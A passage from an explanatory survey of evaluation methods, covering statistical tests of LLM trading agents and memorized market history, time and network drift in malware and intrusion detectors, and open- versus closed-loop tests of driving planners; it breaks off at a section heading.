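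Even a real ability to forecast can be worth nothing after trading costs. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for the tone of headlines had a small but statistically significant relation to the next day's returns. But 82% of the list of top-ranked shares turned over each day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have wiped out the gain.

Correct timestamps also do nothing to show that a headline is true, and fabricated news needs a test of its own.

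### Why a few months cannot establish skill

The usual measure of a trading record is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of cash divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of returns, expressed per year. Suppose that an agent's daily returns above cash are independent, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. After $n$ days, the t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors the mean lies from zero, is $m/(s/\sqrt{n})$. A year has about 252 trading days, so the annual Sharpe ratio is $S = \sqrt{252}\,m/s$, and a record of $Y$ years has $n = 252Y$ days. Therefore

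$$t = \frac{m}{s}\sqrt{252\,Y} = S\sqrt{Y}$$

By convention, a result counts as statistically significant when $t$ reaches about 2, which takes $(2/S)^2$ years for an agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of $S$. An agent with a ratio of 1 would typically need four years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 would need 16. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several language models play the roles in a trading firm. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them, and an agent with a true ratio of 0.22 would typically need more than 80 years to reach significance.

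The formula also gives the standard error of a Sharpe ratio, which is roughly $1/\sqrt{Y}$ for a record of $Y$ years. The standard error is about 1.4 after six months and 1 after a year, so the 95% interval for a one-year record is about 3.9 wide. Wang found the same median width across 26 leaderboard entries.

All of this concerns whether an agent beats cash, which an index fund also does in most good years. Showing that the agent picks shares well requires replacing the Sharpe ratio with alpha divided by the volatility of the return that exposure does not explain. In Wang's runs, each about a year long, alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year. With that much noise, a true alpha of 3% a year would take about 23 years to reach $t = 2$.

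The best of several short trading records overstates the agent's skill, just as the best of several benchmark scores does. If 12 versions of an agent have no skill and their results are independent, the best one will still have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3, on average, after six months. Real versions tend to make similar trades, which lowers that figure, but not to zero.

Running several seeds addresses a different kind of luck, the randomness in the model's own answers. Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could easily have put them in the wrong order. But all the runs use the same market history, so adding seeds doesn't remove the luck in that history.

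### What the model remembers

Testing on earlier years gives a longer record, but the model may have read about those years. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means the order is exactly right and 0 means there is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance. For 2022, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.52, while the small Llama 3.2 3B recalled essentially nothing (0.06).

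rta-bench-1 therefore plays each period once with real names and once blind. In a blind run, companies become codes such as S01, dates become day numbers, and every price series starts at 100. Across 43 matched pairs, the named runs returned 1.3 points more on average, but they also held more of the market, and they showed no more sign of skill at picking shares. In a separate forecasting task, GPT-5.6 Luna did no better with the names than without them. The model remembered 2022 but did not seem to use the memory when trading.

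Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They compared the agents' performance in the second and third quarters of 2021, which the training data could cover, with their performance in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, after the data ended. The market rose 13.8% in the earlier period and 13.4% in the later one, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

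Memory may well have contributed. On a 2,000-question quiz about market history, GPT-4o and two other models averaged 85% to 93%, depending on the type of question. When the researchers altered the news, prices or indicators that the agents saw, 69% to 82% of their predictions stayed the same. This could mean that the agents were reciting history, or that they gave little weight to whichever input had changed.

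The before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only half a year on each side of the cutoff, so the difference between two Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 2. All five agents did worse after the cutoff, but they are not five independent tests, because they shared a model, a set of shares and the same two periods. Two periods with equal market gains can also differ in which shares led and how steadily they rose. Xu and colleagues note that a fall in performance after the cutoff is not enough by itself to identify memorization, because market conditions also change.

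A trend-following rule, which has no memorized market history, would have been a useful control. If its Sharpe ratio had also halved, the market would be the more likely explanation. Wang's comparison of named and blind runs controls for this better because the market is the same in both, although a model may still recognize a famous crash from the shape of the prices. GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current models.

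### Exposure, alpha and random choices

Wang estimated alpha by comparing each day's return with four factors:

$$r_t - c_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 Z_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's return and $c_t$ is the return on short-term government debt. $M_t$ is the market's return above $c_t$. The other three factors are the extra return of small companies over large ones ($Z_t$), of growth stocks over the market ($G_t$) and of recent winners over recent losers ($W_t$). Each $\beta$ is the agent's exposure to a factor, meaning how much its return tends to move with that factor, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise.

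Six models traded the stocks of 56 large US companies in a total of 91 runs. They made decisions once a week, using prices, indicators and headlines. The 2026 test ran from January to 11 November. It began after the training cutoffs of three of the models. The cutoffs of the other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5, fell in January, February or June of that year. All six may have learned what happened in 2020 and 2022 from their training data. The table shows each model's average return across its blind runs.

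| | 2026 (rising market) | 2022 (falling market) | 2020 (crash and rebound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
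| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

Every model lost less than the index fund in 2022, but this is weak evidence that the agents are good at avoiding losses, because on average they had only 44% of their money in shares that year. A portfolio that is half cash loses about half as much when the market falls. The agents timed the 2020 crash badly, with 69% of their money in shares at the peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March and still only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

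In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, though a single year is too short for that to mean much. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so agents of this kind are very unlikely to have a useful positive alpha.

Individual decisions provide more data than returns do, and the agents made 9,101 purchases and sales. Wang replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, repeated this 1,000 times, and ranked the agent's real result against the random ones. The agents averaged the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from agents without skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile, but almost as many, six, ranked below the 5th. The shares that the agents sold beat the index fund by 0.32% over the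 next five days, so the agents would have done slightly better to keep them.

The agents used the news, but it did not improve their returns. All five models that traded regularly tended to choose shares with favourable headlines, but a share's news score had almost no relation to its return over the next week (a rank correlation of 0.004). When Wang removed the headlines, or gave each share another company's headlines, the agents earned about as much as before.

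The agents were much better at following instructions. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt requiring it to keep at least 30% in cash when market indicators signalled uncertainty or danger. In tests on a smaller list of shares and funds, the rule cut the share of money in stocks in all six matched pairs of runs, by 30.3 points on average. It also cut the largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points, but had no measurable effect on returns over the three periods together. A plain instruction to hold 30% in cash at all times gained 11.9 points in 2022 and lost 21.4 in 2020. An owner can therefore use such a rule to limit losses, but should expect lower returns when the market recovers.

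These results have limits. The 56 companies are today's largest, so the list leaves out firms that shrank or failed, and holding all 56 equally would have returned 40.1% in 2020. The agents had no research tools, long-term memory or private data. Wang cites Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026), who found that a language model's scores of headlines published after its training cutoff predicted the price drift that followed, especially for small companies. A test on giant companies, whose shares react to news quickly, would miss most of that drift.

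### Live tests and two production fleets

LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena feed prices and news to agents as they arrive, so these live tests cannot leak future information. But each day happens only once, as Wang points out. Nobody can rerun LiveTradeBench's 50 days live with another seed, and a model released next year can never trade them live. Xu and colleagues add that LiveTradeBench leaves out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, and that Agent Market Arena covered two stocks and two cryptocurrencies for two months.

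*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record. It describes two fleets of agents that a company ran for its users, which traded for a total of 90 days over almost six months of 2026, with a gap of more than two months between the fleets. In the first fleet, a Qwen3 model traded real cryptocurrency in each of 3,505 accounts for 21 days. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit after a fee of 2.3% on every trade.

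The second fleet traded perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset and let a trader borrow to enlarge a bet. About 100 agents were active at a time, mostly trading simulated money at live prices. Between 8 June and 26 July, the fleet lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees do not explain most of the loss. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. But the simulated accounts did not include the cost of slippage (the price moving while an order goes through), so real accounts would probably have done worse.

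Like Wang's agents, those in the second fleet were bad at adjusting their own risk. They typically borrowed enough to make their positions five times larger than the money behind them, whether the market was calm or volatile. Exchange rules forced 0.7% of positions to close in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. Closing each position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points, but no exit rule that Barton and colleagues tried made the fleet profitable.

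It is also easy to overstate the evidence from their record. Trades on the same day are affected by the same market conditions, so treating them as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Because margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of independent trades, a thousand such trades provide about as much evidence as 160 independent ones. In one comparison, an agent lost $88 while an identical agent on a schedule offset by 15 minutes gained $21.

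### Results in the agents' favour

Agents do beat the market in some tests. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models trade 20 large US shares over 82 days in 2025, a period chosen to fall after the models' training cutoffs. Its abstract reports that most models struggled to beat holding the shares. In its results table, however, eight of the 13 earned more than the 0.4% from holding, with the best earning 2.5%, and all 13 had a smaller maximum loss than holding did.

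The advantage is too small to count as skill. The models' returns are averages of three runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.7 percentage points for Kimi-K2, one of the better models. Kimi-K2's return also changed with the number of stocks, from −4.6% with five to 3.2% with ten and −0.5% with 30. The agents may have lost less only because they kept some money in cash, while the comparison portfolio was fully invested.

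*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a trading system with simulated money through a real broker. The account returned 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund returned 14.4%. The system included two language-model analysts, one for company news and one for the economy, but these returns alone don't show whether the analysts helped.

The analysts did not contribute to this result, because the account ran throughout the period on fallbacks, fixed rules that stand in for them. The main rule ranked about 160 shares by their gains over the previous one and three months and bought the top ten. This concentrated bet on recent winners made money in a strong spring market. In the summer the account fell 26.8% from its peak, while the index fund's largest fall was 6.3%. The account's Sharpe ratio was 1.46, lower than the fund's 2.10. An investor who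 borrowed to hold enough of the fund to match the account's volatility would have earned more, before borrowing costs.

The record covers about 0.47 years, so

$$t = 1.46 \times \sqrt{0.47} \approx 1.0$$

That is too low to establish that the strategy beats cash, let alone that it has any alpha. At the same Sharpe ratio, reaching $t = 2$ would take almost two years.

Jia and colleagues then used a backtest to estimate what the analysts would have added. The fixed rules alone returned 56.4%. The return was 55.5% when the analysts advised on the portfolio and 58.7% when they also set the amount of cash. The second analyst recommended the stance that meant holding 5% in cash on 113 of 117 days, and a rule that always held 5% returned 59.0% without a language model.

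These backtests also show that simulated returns are weak evidence. Over the dates both cover, the simulation of the fixed rules beat the real account by 25.8 points, partly because the real account made no trades for 17 sessions in the spring. Using each assessment a day late raised the simulated return of the fixed rules from 56.4% to 72.0%. Older information should not normally help, so most of that gain was probably luck.

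### Newer and stronger models

Wang tested small and mid-size models, and *Profit Mirage* and StockBench used models from 2025 or earlier, so a stronger model might do better. Barton and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models on 416 decisions from their second fleet in June 2026. They gave each model the same information and measured how far its choice fell short of the best available trade. The average shortfall was between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points for all three, a difference well within the noise. When they repeated the same situation three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in 90% to 95%, but the steadier choices were no more profitable.

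The situations came from only seven days, and the models could not gather their own information. The result is a reason to doubt that a better model automatically trades better with the same inputs, but a strong model with better data or research tools could still have an edge.

Each new model also has a later training cutoff, so its record on unseen data starts from zero. Claude Haiku 5.5, with a cutoff in June 2026, had little more than four months of unseen market history by the end of Wang's test. An agent would need a Sharpe ratio above 3 to reach $t = 2$ in that time. By the time a longer record exists, the vendor may have replaced the model, and any edge it had may have shrunk as other traders copied its strategy.

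## Testing malware and intrusion detectors on later and unfamiliar data

Many network-defence agents use a detector to make their predictions. A malware detector estimates whether a file or app is malicious, and an intrusion detector does the same for network traffic, usually one flow at a time. A flow is a summary of a connection between two machines, with details such as how long it lasted and how many packets went each way. The agent's policy for responding to alarms needs separate tests, but even a good policy will go wrong if the detector misses attacks or raises too many false alarms.

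Detectors are easier to test on later data than trading agents are, because thousands of new cases appear within a few months. Researchers often lose this advantage by shuffling old and new cases together before the test.

### How a shuffled test reveals the future

In ten-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles the data, divides them into ten parts, trains the detector on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. The method works well when the data don't change over time, but malware does change. It also comes in families whose members resemble one another. Shuffling puts members of nearly every family in the training data, including families that appeared later than many of the test samples. A detector in use has to recognize new families that were not in its training data.

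Drebin, a well-known detector of Android malware, shows how ageing works. For each app it records whether each of several hundred thousand features is present ($x_j = 1$) or absent ($x_j = 0$). A feature might be a permission the app requests or a web address it contacts. Drebin learns a weight $w_j$ for each feature and a constant $b$, and flags the app if the score $\sum_j w_j x_j + b$ is zero or more. If $m_j$ is the rate at which feature $j$ becomes more common in malware, the average score of malware changes at the rate

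$$\sum_j w_j m_j$$

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, used this sum to find out why the detector decays. They trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on later ones. After ten months, the average malware score had fallen below zero, so the typical malicious app looked harmless. About 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the fall. Some were signs of malware that malicious apps had stopped using. Others, such as common web addresses, were signs of harmless apps that had started to appear in malware. A shuffled test hides this decay because the detector also trains on later apps.

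### The TESSERACT rules

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and the harmless samples must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in use. For Android the researchers chose 10%, from estimates that ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

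The tester trains the detector once, divides the later data into periods such as months, and scores each month separately. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of malicious samples that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The area under time then condenses the monthly scores $f_1, \dots, f_N$ into one number between 0 and 1:

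$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose a detector's F1 scores in four successive months are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. The measure is the mean of the averages of neighbouring months, which are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60, so the detector gets about 0.73. A detector that improved from 0.50 to 0.90 through the same values would also get 0.73, so a buyer needs the monthly scores as well. The measure has nevertheless become popular, and *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that used it to rank malware detectors on apps from 2020 to 2022.

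### What the rules did to published results

Pendlebury and colleagues trained three Android malware detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. One detector, Drebin, had an F1 of 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation but an area under time of only 0.58. MaMaDroid scored 0.83 and 0.32 on the same measures. Its developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. A neural network that used Drebin's features had the highest area under time, 0.64, which seemed to show that deep learning maintained its performance better over time.

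That advantage did not last when Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study and tested Drebin and the neural network, now called DeepDrebin, on two more years of apps. The table gives F1 for cross-validation and the area under time for the rest.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
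| Trained on 2014, tested on 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on all four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Retrained every month, tested on all four years | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Part of the gap between cross-validation and the later tests comes from the amount of training data. In cross-validation, the detectors trained on nine-tenths of five years of apps, about four times as many as the 2014 apps used to train detectors for the later tests. But the detectors tested on 2015 and 2017 apps had the same training data, and Drebin's score still fell from 0.75 in the first quarter of 2015 to 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017, so the age of the training data probably explains most of the loss.

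Monthly retraining recovered most of the lost performance, but it required correct labels for 201,490 apps over the four years, or about 138 a day. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand. Labelling only the 1% of each month's apps about which the detector was least certain raised the two scores to 0.63 and 0.65, nearly half of the gain from full retraining.

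### Why rarity alone can ruin a detector

As the earlier malware example showed, precision falls when malicious samples become rarer, so a test with too much malware overstates it. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of malicious samples and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If $\pi$ is the share of samples that are malicious, its precision is

$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

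Precision is 99% when half of the samples are malicious, but 49% when one in a hundred is, so most alarms are then false. At one in a thousand, precision is 9%. F1 falls from 0.97 to 0.65 when the malicious share drops from half to one in a hundred. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the share of malware in the test.

The false-alarm rate can also drift, even while a detector still ranks malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) took a detector trained on three months of Windows files and tested it on each later month. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, never fell below 0.9986. But the researchers had set the alarm threshold to produce false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files, and in one month the actual rate was 0.62%. If the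 detector catches 96% of malware and one file in a hundred is malicious, that increase cuts precision from 91% to 61%.

The detector also did worse on new malware families, catching between 70% and 96% of them, compared with 97% to 99% of familiar ones. The new families' share of a month's malware grew from 1.3% to 18%. In the last two months, the detector caught 96.2% of all malware, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5%.

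This is much milder than the decay on Android. Kan and colleagues also found less drift outside Android, with an area under time of 0.80 over 21 months for Windows programs and 0.97 over ten weeks for PDF files, though ten weeks may be too short to show drift. Windows detectors do worse over longer gaps. *EXE-Bench* (2026) compares 30 of them on files collected five years after the training data, and finds that most of the deep-learning detectors withstand neither the passage of time nor small alterations to the files.

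### Tests that follow the rules can still mislead

The result of a time-ordered test depends on which year the tester picks. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained five Android malware detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years. On the collection that Kan and colleagues had used, a detector called MalScan scored between 0.42 and 0.83. It beat Drebin on the last pair of years but scored 0.10 to 0.33 lower on the other three, so a researcher who tested only the last pair would have recommended the wrong detector. Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation across several pairs of years.

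The choice of collection also affects scores. Drebin averaged 0.72 on that collection and 0.88 on another, although both cover the same years and obey the three rules. Detectors also don't always get steadily worse as they age. *McNdroid* (2026) trains detectors on Android apps from 2013. They do far worse on all later apps, but not always worst on the most distant years.

Putting samples in time order also requires correct dates. Both TESSERACT studies relied on a date stored inside each app. Attackers can change this date, and Android development kits released after 2016 remove it by default. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the dates of about 25,000 of their apps with the dates when a scanning service first recorded them and found no conflict. But their data ended in 2016, so the dates of the 2017 and 2018 apps are less trustworthy.

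In malware tests, as in backtests, a language model may have memorized the test cases during training. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that classify Android apps without training on labelled examples. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while one conventional detector trained on older apps fell from 92% to 62%. The agents still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021. These results may not show that the agents resist drift, because any recent language model has a training cutoff later than 2021, which breaks the first TESSERACT rule. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) acknowledges the same problem, since all the files in its nine-month test are older than the model.

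### Moving an intrusion detector to another network

A company that buys an intrusion detector usually gets one trained on another network's traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, point out that every network has its own users, layout and internet provider, so the same attack can look different on each. Most published tests don't account for this, because they use one dataset for both training and testing. Among the studies reviewed in *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the most used datasets were still CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, two recordings of staged attacks on test networks.

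In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) first repeated the usual test on a shuffled split of the 2017 set, where a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) reached an F1 of 0.997. Campos then trained detectors on each set to classify flows only as attack or non-attack, and tested them on the other set.

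| Trained on | Tested on | Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.776 |
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 87.7% | 0.517 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 99.6% | 0.381 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 53.8% | 0.459 |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32.5% | 0.430 |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 25.6% | 0.274 |

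AdaBoost and XGBoost also combine many decision trees, but build them one after another so that each corrects earlier errors.

Even the best result in the table, the random forest's F1 of 0.776 on the 2018 set, is weaker than it looks. Campos had discarded most of the harmless traffic in that set, so attacks made up 58% of its flows, compared with 20% in the 2017 set. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of attacks, $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, or 0.73 on the 2018 set. The forest's recall and balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on attacks and on harmless flows) imply false alarms on about 11% of harmless flows. With attacks at 20%, its F1 would be about 0.64. On a network where one flow in a hundred is an attack, only about 6% of the flows it flagged would be attacks.

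Flagging everything is a useful baseline for other cross-network tests too. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, used two other datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. Their random forest was right on 95.1% and 99.8% of cases within the two datasets, but on only 38.1% and 39.5% when it was trained on one and tested on the other. Logistic regression, a simpler model, reached 77.8% accuracy when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT. However, its precision and recall imply that about 78% of the test cases were attacks and that it flagged nearly all of them, so its training helped no more on the new network than flagging everything would have.

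In their tests across datasets, Hossain and colleagues gave their detectors only the seven features that the two datasets share. Their tests within one dataset used all of its features, so the missing features may explain some of the fall. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, avoided this problem by using the same 16 features throughout. They trained four small detectors on traffic from one network of industrial devices, where each reached an F1 of 0.97. When attacks made up their natural share of the traffic, F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second network and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third. Flagging all traffic as attacks would have scored 0.19 on the second network and 0.14 on the third, where it would have beaten all four detectors.

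In samples that Hakim and colleagues call balanced, the third network looked easier than the second. However, their figures imply that attacks made up about 37% of the third network's sample and only 10% of the second's. That difference largely explains the reversal, which is therefore not evidence about which network is harder.

### Shortcuts in the data

A detector can score well by learning a feature, often the port number, that accompanies attacks in one dataset but has little to do with attacking. A port is a number that directs a connection to a particular service on a machine, such as 443 for secure web pages. If the staged attacks in a dataset always target the same few ports, a detector can identify them by port alone. Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work by Engelen and colleagues in which the destination port alone was enough for high accuracy on a popular dataset.

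Hakim and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by replacing exact port numbers with four broad categories, but the detectors relied on the categories instead. In the decision tree, the five most influential features all described ports and accounted for 83% of the total influence. The most influential was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic on the training network but only 0.42% and 0.09% on the other two networks.

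That could explain the collapse by itself, but the researchers did not test the detectors without any port information. They cite a study by Bilal and colleagues in which detectors trained without ports or network addresses still lost up to 30 points of F1 between industrial datasets, so ports are unlikely to explain the whole collapse.

Campos found a different warning sign in the 2018 set. A detector recognised many cross-site scripting attacks, which hide malicious code in the content of web pages, even though the flow data do not include that content. The detector had probably learned some quirk of how the attacks were staged, such as their timing.

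Chow and colleagues showed that a malware detector can rely on a shortcut. They trained Drebin on harmless and malicious apps, taking one class from Google Play and the other from elsewhere. Drebin scored 0.90 on a test with the same arrangement but 0.08 when they swapped the markets, because it had mostly learned to recognise which market an app came from.

### Age, network or faulty data

When a detector does badly on new data, the remedy depends on the cause. Regular updates help if the detector is out of date, and local training data help if the network is different. Neither is much use if the original test data were faulty. A comparison can separate these causes only if it changes one thing at a time.

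| Suspected cause | Keep the same | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Network, features and test month | A detector trained on old data with one trained on recent data |
| Different network | Dates, features and labelling | A detector trained elsewhere with one trained on local traffic |
| Faulty data | Detector and split | Results before and after correcting labels, removing a suspected shortcut or swapping sources |
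| Rarity of attacks | Detector and alarm threshold | Precision at the test's share of attacks with precision at the expected share |

The 2017 and 2018 intrusion datasets differ in both date and network, so either difference could explain a fall in score from one to the other. Campos's other experiments suggest that much of the fall comes from a third cause, the way the data were split. A single attack campaign produces many nearly identical flows, and a shuffled split puts some of them in training and some in the test. Campos kept each campaign together (or each day, where the data did not identify campaigns) and tested detectors on campaigns absent from their training. On the 2017 set, this lowered the best F1 from 0.997 in the shuffled 70/30 test to 0.596, with no change of network.

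Faulty data seem to explain a good part of that fall. Another group had rebuilt the flows from the original 2017 traffic and corrected the labels. On this version, the same strict test gave 0.949. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the corrected version also has different features and Campos kept only its successful attacks, which may be easier to detect. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute all of the original fall to drift.

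Changing networks added almost no difficulty for the random forest tested on 2018 traffic. It caught 68.3% of attacks when trained on the 2017 set and 68.6% when trained on other campaigns from the 2018 set, with about the same balanced accuracy. XGBoost did worse across networks, with a balanced accuracy on the 2017 set of 0.723 when trained on other campaigns from that set and 0.543 when trained on the 2018 set (guessing would give 0.5). These comparisons probably understate the effect of changing networks, because the two datasets used largely the same attack tools, while a campaign held out of training may involve a tool absent from the training data. Repeating the cross-network test on corrected versions of both sets would help, but Campos left out the corrected 2018 set for lack of computing power.

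The effect of age is easier to isolate if the data cover enough time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however a researcher splits it. The Windows study isolated this effect well by running the old detector and the retrained one on the same files from the same months, so the 3.3-point difference in recall came from their training.

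Testing for a network effect requires some labelled local traffic. Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 labelled samples from the second network to their decision tree's training data, and its F1 on that network rose from 0.17 to 0.64. The features were therefore informative there, but the detector had to learn a different relation between them and attacks. One of the small neural networks did not improve with any amount of local data they tried, so a buyer should run this check on the detector they are considering.

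*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* tested a detector on files from a new source. At its original alarm thresholds, the detector missed about half of the malware, but it still did well at ranking malicious files above harmless ones. In such cases, the owner can set a new threshold using a sample of local files, without retraining the detector.

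## Testing driving planners in traffic that reacts

A driving system's decisions change what happens next. If the car edges to the left, its cameras show the road from a new position a moment later, and a driver in the next lane may brake. A recording of someone else's drive contains neither the new view nor the braking. Testers can use recorded files for a malware detector because its verdict on one file does not change which file comes next.

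### From forecast to steering

In a typical driving system, the predictor forecasts where each nearby road user may go over the next few seconds. The planner uses those forecasts to pick a path for the car, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The system makes a new plan often ten times a second, so the car usually follows only the beginning of each one.

PDM-Closed, one of the planners tested in *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), follows written rules. It proposes several paths along the lane, simulates each one, scores the results and picks the best. Many learned planners instead imitate recordings of human drivers. In an end-to-end system, a trained model turns camera images into a path, though it may still forecast other road users as an intermediate step.

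### What the car can change in each test

The simplest open-loop score is distance error. The tester shows the planner a recorded moment and measures how far its planned positions $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_K$ lie from the positions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that the human driver reached:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat p_k - p_k \rVert$$

Scoring a planner by its distance from the human driver's path penalizes safe alternatives, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. If the human overtook a parked van and the planner would have waited behind it, the planner scores worse even if waiting was just as good. Distance error can also reward a planner that ignores the road. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a simple network that used only the car's own speed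 and acceleration matched the best distance errors on a popular dataset.

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, scores what a plan would lead to. It takes a four-second plan made at one recorded moment and computes

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault and DAC for staying on the drivable area. A serious failure on either reduces the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort and EP measures progress along the route. A plan that is perfect except for a 0.8 for progress still scores 0.92, so excessive caution lowers the score only slightly. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the plan is.

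Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-game graphics. The car carries out its plans step by step. Its score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The penalty for hitting a vehicle is 0.6, so a car that finishes the route but hits one other car scores 60 out of 100.

Traffic does not always react in a closed-loop test. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes how nuPlan, a simulator built on real-world recordings, can run closed-loop tests with or without reactive traffic.

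| Test | Does the car's position follow its own plans? | Do other road users react? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error | No | No |
| NAVSIM | For a single four-second plan | No |
| nuPlan with replayed traffic | Yes | No |
| nuPlan with rule-following traffic | Yes | Vehicles do; pedestrians and cyclists do not |
| nuPlan-R | Yes | The vehicles most relevant to the car do |

Wang and colleagues call Bench2Drive's traffic reactive, while Peng and colleagues class it as non-reactive. Either way, the car's earlier errors affect the situations it faces later.

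### How small errors grow

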